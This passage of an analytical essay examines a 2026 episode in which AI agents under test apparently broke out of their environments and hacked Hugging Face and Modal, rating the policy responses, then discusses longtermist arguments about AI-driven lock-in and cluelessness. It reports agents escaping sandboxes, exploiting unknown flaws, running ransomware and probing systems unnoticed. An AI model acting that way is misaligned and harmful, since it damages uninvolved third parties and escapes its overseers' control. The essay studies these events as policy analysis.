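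These majorities predate the breaches. In July 2023 a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute found that 72 per cent of American voters wanted AI development to slow down and 8 per cent wanted it to speed up. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of respondents who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, after ChatGPT's launch, and was 50 per cent in 2025. The pollsters' questions differ too much for their results to be compared directly, but they show that legislators who wanted to slow AI down had most voters on their side long before any agent broke into Hugging Face.

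### What was already moving

In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face breach became public, Trump signed an executive order creating a framework for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, WTOP reported. The law professor Kate Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, adds that the administration used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public, and that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. Officials therefore made the main federal change of 2026 because they were worried about people using AI to hack, not because of the breach.

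Warnings about agents acting on their own had also appeared. In April, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages, but this appeared inside a 244-page document. On 1 July, the security firm Sysdig described what seemed to be the first ransomware operation that an AI agent ran from start to finish. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. This did far more damage than anything that happened to Hugging Face. According to Digital Spirits, which collected these cases, policymakers reacted little or not at all.

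OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face on 13 May. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, the researcher who discovered this, told Reuters that catching it at the time could have prevented the July breach, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. The May activity was a missed warning of the July breach, roughly as the 1977 Davis-Besse incident was for Three Mile Island.

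### If the breach had not happened

It is hard to construct a counterfactual that removes the breach but changes little else. If Hugging Face had repaired the flaws that the agents used, the agents might have broken in somewhere else. They were looking for answers wherever they could find them, and on 9 July they had already taken over part of a customer's application at another company, Modal. A better counterfactual requires only one extra conversation, in which the OpenAI staff who noticed the agents' messages in May mentioned them to the security team that dealt with the outage on 5 July. The team would then have kept the hacking tests switched off while it closed the gaps.

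In that world, OpenAI would have repaired its test environment in July, but with less urgency and probably without a general pause. Astra would still have turned out to be good at hacking in August, so some extra safeguards and perhaps a short delay would have followed. The June order would still have been in force.

The earlier intrusions would also still have been in the companies' logs, and sooner or later another case would have got attention. The replacement formula gives a rough estimate of when. In the roughly eight months between 13 November 2025, when Anthropic announced the espionage campaign, and 21 July 2026, one AI hacking incident provoked a strong response. At that rate, the chance that no equivalent would have come by early December 2026 is about 58 per cent. If the rate had doubled as agents improved, the chance is about 33 per cent. Over two years, it is about 5 per cent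 at the original rate and less than 1 per cent at the doubled rate.

An estimate from a single success is very crude, but it suggests that the answer depends on the date. Without the breach, many effects of its publicity might well be missing in December 2026, but almost all of them would probably have happened some other way by the summer of 2028.

### If OpenAI had never disclosed it

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, writes in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that no current policy on frontier models would have required the companies to disclose the breach, even to a government agency. By her account, OpenAI could have said nothing after it connected its agents to the attack on 20 July.

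If OpenAI's role had not become public, the company would still have known what its agents could do, and would have had most of the same reasons to isolate its tests and extend its monitoring. Everyone else would have known only that an unidentified AI system had attacked Hugging Face, as Hugging Face had announced. State attorneys general would not have known which company to write to. Anthropic would have had less reason to reread 141,000 old test runs, and METR and Redwood would not have investigated OpenAI's agents and published their findings in August.

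Even without the disclosure, the secret might have come out. Hugging Face suspected a leading AI company and had reported the attack to the police, and several people with inside knowledge of OpenAI were soon talking to Reuters. But outside researchers would have found attribution harder. They identified several later cases by comparing them with behaviour known to be typical of OpenAI's agents, and they would have had less to compare them with.

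The two imagined worlds separate the effects of what OpenAI learned from the effects of publicity. What OpenAI learned mostly changed its own safety practice, while publicity mostly changed how officials and other companies behaved.

### Rating each change

In the table, "caused" means that without the Hugging Face breach, probably nothing comparable would have happened by early December 2026. "Hastened" means that something comparable was already on its way, and the breach made it happen sooner or made it stronger. The ratings are judgements, and they assume that the other intrusions would have happened even without the breach.

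| Change | Without the breach | Breach kept secret | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops risky research work in July and isolates its tests | Smaller repairs | Much the same | Caused |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | Perhaps a short one, over Astra | Probably a pause, perhaps shorter | Caused, with moderate confidence |
| Wider monitoring at OpenAI | Later, for Astra | Much the same | Hastened |
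| OpenAI's 11-day pause in September | The escape might have gone unnoticed | Probably still a pause | Caused, with low confidence |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Perhaps released with warnings | Perhaps withheld | Caused, with low confidence |
| Anthropic reviews its old tests | Later | Later | Hastened |
| State investigations of OpenAI's agents | None yet | None until a leak | Caused |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced later | Introduced later | Hastened |
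| Companies support coordinated limits | Later and more cautiously | Later | Hastened |
| Government vetting of new models | The same | The same | Unaffected |
| Capital spending | The same | The same | Unaffected |
| Majority for slower AI | The same | The same | Probably unaffected |

The support for limits is the most important entry and among the hardest to rate. By the end of July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Nolan writes that the rogue agents prompted the letter. But the letter is about AI that builds better AI, which already worried many of the signatories, and a letter with so many signatures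 usually takes weeks to organise.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, raising each limit only after showing adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but argued that companies could easily game this measure and that it misses much of what makes models capable. Altman and Brockman said their aim was to keep superintelligence under human control, a concern both companies had expressed for years. The link to July is the vocabulary, as Kaplan's article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, is named after the letter. In process tracing, this is "straw in the wind"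 evidence, which is suggestive but weak. No company has yet accepted a binding limit.

### Was it a warning shot, an advertisement or old news?

Nate Soares, the director of MIRI and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called the breach "a warning shot to not make them smarter", and said that heeding it would probably take global cooperation. OpenAI also calls it a warning shot, but concludes that the industry needs better safeguards and should slow down when they lag behind. The warning has had some effect by OpenAI's standard, but has failed so far by Soares's, since OpenAI released a stronger model within about seven weeks of the disclosure. The breach met several criteria for a warning shot, because it was sudden and nobody doubted that AI was responsible. But it did not cause a backlash strong enough to overcome a president who did not want to slow down.

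Klonick thinks the breach was real but OpenAI's account of it was self-serving. She writes that the company's apology doubles as an advertisement for models so capable that they hacked a real business by accident, and that it came while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) makes the same point about publicity but argues that the implications are real and reach well beyond one company. Klonick worries that legislators who accept the picture of an unstoppable machine will respond with a kill switch, when the actual failure was a company that weakened its own safeguards and exposed a stranger to harm. She wants incident reporting, independent audits of how companies contain their tests, and liability for harm to third parties. She also warns that a bad rule would be hard to undo, as the rule behind website cookie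 notices has been.

Some of the later evidence supports Klonick's description of OpenAI as an ordinary firm that cut corners. OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during this test could fall by more than a factor of 100 in the ordinary ChatGPT set-up, so the missing safeguards mattered a great deal. The Kill Switch Act is also a poor fit for internal tests. Klonick's account of the company's marketing has held up less well. Astral Codex Ten rightly argues that a company would not invent an incident that made it stop training, but Klonick never said that OpenAI staged the breach. Later events are a better reply, because a company seeking flattering publicity would hardly want outsiders to show, month after month, that it had failed to notice what its own agents were doing.

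People who reject the view that the breach was hype can also claim too much. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, warned in July against citing the breach as proof that alignment methods do not work, because OpenAI might not have applied them to some of the models involved.

Digital Spirits thinks that little about the breach was new. It says this one attracted attention when the others did not partly because it made a good story, and partly because OpenAI, which had the authority to say so, announced that it mattered. Digital Spirits concedes that OpenAI's model did something new by finding and using a previously unknown software flaw, which makes the breach more serious than the cases at Anthropic. The Hugging Face breach also had no human attacker to blame, unlike the one in Mexico, so the questions went straight to the developer. The probing in May had no attacker either, but nobody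 announced it, and no legislator proposed anything.

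## Can a local harm affect the long-term future?

The breaches of 2026 delayed a few companies by weeks. Whether such an event could also matter in a thousand or a million years is a much harder question, and the default answer is no. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, a forum post, puts the sceptical view plainly: the effects of our actions tend to "wash out", often within years and even more so over centuries. (Longtermists think that what we ought to do now depends mainly on its effects on the far future.)

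An effect can fade, as Chernobyl's effect on reactor building did in some regions after ten to thirty years. A later decision can reverse it, as happened to the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams. The effect can also end because the same change would have happened later anyway, as when a second scandal would have produced the same law.

### The future as an area under a curve

Ord treats the value of the future as the area under a curve. The height of the curve, v(t), is how much value exists per year at time t. On a simple utilitarian view that would be all happiness minus all suffering, but it could also include knowledge, art or the natural world. If humanity's future ends after τ years, its total value is

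V = ∫ v(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = τ

which equals the average height of the curve, v̄, multiplied by τ. The model works only if we can add up value from different times, and it leaves out any part of morality that does not concern value, such as unbreakable rules. Ord also counts a benefit in the distant future as much as an equal benefit today.

He defines four simple ways to change the curve. The table applies them to an invented future that lasts a million years. The value of that future is 1 unit a year now, 10 at the end and 8 on average, for a total of 8 million units. The formulas assume that something outside our control, such as the ageing of the sun, fixes the end date.

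| Change | What happens to the curve | Value added | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Everything comes δ years earlier | (v at the end − v now) × δ | 0.2 years earlier: 1.8 units |
| Speed-up | Everything happens γ times as fast | (v at the end − v̄) × (1 − 1/γ) × τ | 0.1 per cent faster: about 2,000 units |
| Gain | Every year is better by a fixed amount δ | δ × τ | 0.001 units a year: 1,000 units |
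| Enhancement | Every year is γ times as good | (γ − 1) × v̄ × τ | 0.1 per cent better: 8,000 units |

An incident that only hastens AI produces an advancement, and one that only delays it produces a negative advancement. OpenAI's largest training run lost at most 72 days, or about 0.2 years. If we assume, very generously, that this delayed all human progress by 0.2 years, the future would lose 0.2 years at its final level and gain 0.2 years at today's level. With a final level ten times today's, the net loss would equal 1.8 years of the world as it is now, whether the future lasted a million years or a billion.

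Even this estimate exaggerates the loss if other companies make up the time. If the world has caught up after ten years, when the curve is at 1.2, the loss is (1.2 − 1) × 0.2, or 0.04 units. A delay can also be a gain. If a dangerous technology will end humanity's future, and the delay postpones that technology along with everything else, humanity gains 0.2 years at today's level and loses nothing.

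A change in the rate of progress counts as a speed-up only if it would not have happened anyway. Ord thinks the invention of farming probably fails this test, because people in at least five parts of the world began farming independently. Whoever started first only made it happen earlier. The phonetic alphabet is a better candidate because people invented it just once. An AI capability that several companies are close to reaching looks much more like farming. It is also hard for an event to count as a gain or an enhancement, since most improvements would eventually have come without it.

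Ord compares all this with reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe. If an action multiplies the chance of surviving the near future by γ, it adds (γ − 1) × v̄ × τ, the same formula as for an enhancement. In the invented future, raising that chance by one part in a million is worth 8 units, more than four times the value lost to the delay. The delay is therefore a net gain if it raises the chance by more than about one part in 4.4 million. On these numbers, nearly everything depends on whether the pause made a catastrophe more or less likely. An incident can make one less likely if safety work continues during the pause, but its effect is then more than a delay.

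### How long does a difference last?

Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* models how long an event's effect lasts. Suppose an event puts the world in a state it would not otherwise have been in, such as having a law on cloned voices. The difference lasts until what Tarsney calls an exogenous nullifying event, which either ends the state, as a repeal would, or would have brought it about anyway, as another scandal might. After that, it no longer matters whether the original event happened.

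If nullifying events occur at a steady average rate of r a year, the chance that none has occurred after t years is e^(−rt). This is the same reasoning as in the replacement formula, except that r also includes reversals. If nothing can matter after T years, the expected duration of the difference is

(1 − e^(−rT)) / r

which is very close to 1/r when T is long. Suppose that another scandal would have produced the voice law after four years on average, a rate of 0.25, and that legislatures repeal such laws after 20 years on average, a rate of 0.05. Then r is 0.3 and the expected difference lasts 3.3 years. With no chance of a replacement it would last 20.

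An action's expected value is the yearly value of the difference, multiplied by how long the difference is expected to last and by how much the action changes the probability of getting it. Tarsney uses this to compare two ways of spending a million dollars. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, which he counts as one unit. By his deliberately cautious estimate, work on preventing extinction would raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by two in 100 trillion. The table shows how many units the extinction work is worth at different rates, depending on whether people stay on Earth or eventually settle other stars.

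| Nullifying events | Expected duration on Earth | Value if people stay on Earth | Value if they settle other stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 100 years | 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| One per 10,000 years | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| One per million years | 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| One per 100 million years | 99 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

If people stay on Earth, work to prevent extinction is about ten times as valuable when events that would cancel its effect are ten times rarer. If people spread through space, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, and over some ranges the same change makes the work 10,000 times as valuable. The work is worth more than the health programmes if such events happen less than about once every 7,400 years with space settlement, or once every 83 million years without it.

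The long-term importance of an AI incident also depends on r, the rate at which later events nullify its effects. Tarsney suspects that r is higher for changes to institutions and values than for extinction, because people can undo such changes or could have made them later anyway. If a law has a 1 per cent chance of being nullified each year, its effect is expected to last about a century, which is long for a law but negligible on the scale of Ord's curve.

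Uncertainty about r changes this. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that r is 0.1, so that the difference lasts ten years, and a 1 per cent chance that r is one in a million, so that it lasts a million years. The expected duration is then about 10,000 years, and 99.9 per cent of it comes from the unlikely case. Tarsney finds the same pattern in his results and is uneasy about it, because the case for caring about the far future may rest on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. For AI incidents, the question is whether anything could plausibly make r that small.

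### Could AI make an outcome last?

William MacAskill thinks AI could affect the long-term future. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he argues that past upheaval is a poor guide to whether change will continue, because a roulette ball also moves unpredictably before it settles in one slot. Regimes and moral codes have changed partly because people could not control the future. Leaders died, children disagreed with their parents, and institutions drifted from their founders' purposes. New inventions, natural disasters and foreign rivals also upset existing arrangements.

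MacAskill expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to weaken each of these causes of change. In his main example, a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution trains an AGI to understand and enforce the document, gives it control of the police and the army, and stores copies of the AGI in many places. Whenever the working versions might have drifted, the power reloads the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

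Other changes could have similar effects. Rulers might live indefinitely, as digital minds or through medicine that stops ageing. Most new minds would probably be AI systems whose designers choose their values, so a dictator might not need to frighten anyone into obedience. People could alter their own minds to make a religious or political belief unshakeable. Once nearly all possible technologies existed, no new invention would upset the balance of power. Competition could also stop, either because one group ruled the world or because defence was so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anyone else. He thinks defence might have this advantage between star systems, so whoever first claimed a star system could keep it.

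A ruler does not need all this at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government uses 10 years of security to become secure for the next 20, then uses those to become secure for the next 40, and so on. Whether this works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. If the government has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each term, it has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten terms, or about 10,000 years, and will eventually lose power. But if the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves with every term, the chance that it never loses power is about 81 per cent.

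MacAskill estimates that about a third of the uncertainty about the value of the future, measured as variance, will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control. He thinks the individual mechanisms that could cause this are likely enough to matter, but he is not confident that they will arise. He also doubts that extinction is uniquely permanent. If people died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would rebuild civilisation, and he sees around a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. In Tarsney's terms, these are nullifying events too.

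### Objections to lock-in

The economist Robin Hanson criticized an earlier version of the argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias). He argues that immortality does not give anyone stable values, since companies, cities and nations can last indefinitely and their values still change a great deal. Software is easy to copy, but it decays as the systems around it change. Immortality does not bring power either, since many immortal minds could compete forever. Hanson therefore thinks that MacAskill's argument requires a single power to take over the world, and he doubts that any AI system will improve fast enough to do so. He adds that even a ruler of the whole Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

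The 2025 version answers part of this. Checking each system against a stored original is a remedy for drift that companies and nations have never had, and a world in which defence always wins could be stable without a single ruler. A lock-in lasting a billion years would also be long enough for most purposes, even though it would eventually end. But stored originals help only if the people in charge keep consulting them and someone can build an AI system that reliably pursues the purpose it is given. After the breaches of 2026, we can't assume that anyone can do this yet. A failure of control might also be permanent, which would make it a lock-in that no ruler had planned.

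Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* also calls three claims behind MacAskill's earlier argument contentious: that society is fairly easy to shape now, that people can shape the values of the future, and that history shows "early plasticity, later rigidity". This matters for judging incidents because, if no period of rigidity is coming, the present is no more important than any other time.

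Hanson also warns that attempts to prevent a bad lock-in could cause one. MacAskill's book proposed limits on competition between countries, so that humanity would have time to reflect on its values. Hanson thinks a central authority strong enough to impose such limits could itself fix one set of values in place. A frightened response to an AI incident could carry the same risk if it put every powerful system under one agency.

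### An incident just before a lock-in

If some arrangements do become permanent, an incident could matter a great deal by changing what is in place when that happens. For the voice law, with r at 0.3, the chance that the effect still exists is 74 per cent if a lock-in comes one year later, 22 per cent after five years and about a quarter of 1 per cent after 20. The law's effect could therefore disappear or last for millennia, depending on when lock-in happens, which nobody knows.

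MacAskill gives the founding of the United States as an example of a temporary effect that might become permanent. The founders wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have lasted, with changes, for more than 250 years. If the United States leads the development of superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders will have shaped the long-term future in a way they could not have foreseen.

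Two effects of an AI incident seem most likely to be locked in this way. One is a change in who holds power. If an attack leads a government to take over its leading AI company, and a lock-in follows within a few years, the people then running the government may stay in charge. The other is a change in which company leads. Suppose a company is 60 days ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for 72 days after a breach. This delay is trivial on Ord's curve, but MacAskill thinks a small lead could become a decisive advantage once AI systems improve themselves rapidly. In that case, the pause would decide which company gains the advantage.

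Every step in such a story lowers its probability. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a lock-in within five years is 10 per cent, the chance that the incident's effect survives until then is 22 per cent, and the chance that the lock-in preserves that particular feature is 20 per cent. The probability of the whole story is then about 0.4 per cent, which is small but far larger than the probabilities in Tarsney's example. It is harder to say whether the result would be good or bad, because a pause might put a more careful company in the lead, or a more reckless one.

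### Cluelessness

In one sense, every local harm changes the long-term future. Greaves's *Cluelessness* gives the example of helping an old woman across the road. This changes when both people reach every later place, and it delays others by a few seconds. Before long, it changes when some couple conceives, and therefore which child they have. Everything that child and the child's descendants do then depends partly on the decision to help. The pension thief's phone call must have had the same kind of effect, because it changed the clerk's afternoon.

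James Lenman used this point in 2000 to argue against consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends on its consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) summarizes his argument that we can foresee only a tiny fraction of an action's consequences, so if consequences decide what is right, we can hardly ever know what is right. By the same reasoning, no one could say whether an AI incident made the long-term future better or worse.

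Greaves rejects the popular replies that an action's distant effects fade to nothing or cancel out. The first reply, which the philosopher J. J. C. Smart illustrated with the last ripples on a pond, fails because the number of people whose identity an action changes grows with each generation. The second fails because good and bad effects cancel out only partly. If each of 10,000 effects is equally likely to add or subtract one unit, the total will on average be about 80 units away from zero, and with a million effects it will be about 800 units away. The total effect therefore grows with time, although nobody can tell in which direction.

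These possible effects do cancel in expected value. For every story in which the theft leads to a dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an exactly matching story in which the dictator arises because the theft didn't happen. We have no reason to think either is more likely, so we can give them equal probability, and together they don't affect the comparison. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

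Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which tells us to give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no evidence favouring any of them. The principle can contradict itself. If you know nothing about the colour of a book, dividing the options into "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of one half, while dividing them into ten colours gives it one tenth. Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle. Medical researchers make similar assumptions before they see any data, and hardly anyone ignores a doctor's advice for that reason. Mason defends the principle more modestly in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), arguing that we cannot justify it independently but could not make any rational decisions without it.

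The principle of indifference fails when there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. Her main example is giving away bed nets that protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives also affects population size, and there are serious arguments that a larger population would do long-term good and others that it would do long-term harm. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we cannot assume they cancel out.

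Pausing AI development after a breach is the same kind of case. It gives safety researchers more time, but it may also help a less careful rival. Suppose an analyst can say only that the pause changes humanity's chance of survival by somewhere between minus and plus one part in 10,000. In the invented future of 8 million units, that range runs from 800 units lost to 800 gained, which is far larger than the 1.8 units lost through delay. Greaves suggests representing this uncertainty with a set of probability estimates instead of a single one. When the best option depends on which estimate in the set is used, she thinks the most promising view is that there is no definite answer to which option is permissible. That would explain why such decisions feel uncomfortable, though she is not sure the discomfort is rational, since choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children has the same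 structure.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which leaves the problem worse than she believes. Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), an earlier answer to Lenman, is more optimistic. It argues on statistical grounds that we can have good reason to think a pattern of action tends to turn out well, even when we cannot trace the effects of a single instance. This is a good defence of preventing hospital errors and fraud in general, but it helps much less with a lock-in, which may happen only once and so offers no pattern to learn from.

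A commenter on Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness" objects that complex cluelessness would also apply to purely selfish decisions, yet nobody wanders blindly into traffic. Someone who steps in front of a car, however, knows the most important effect on their own life, and no argument of similar weight points the other way. The effects we can predict from an AI incident are usually local, such as a patient's death or a stolen pension fund. These are reason enough to prevent the incident. But if a lock-in is possible, the incident's largest effects may be ones for which we have reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them.
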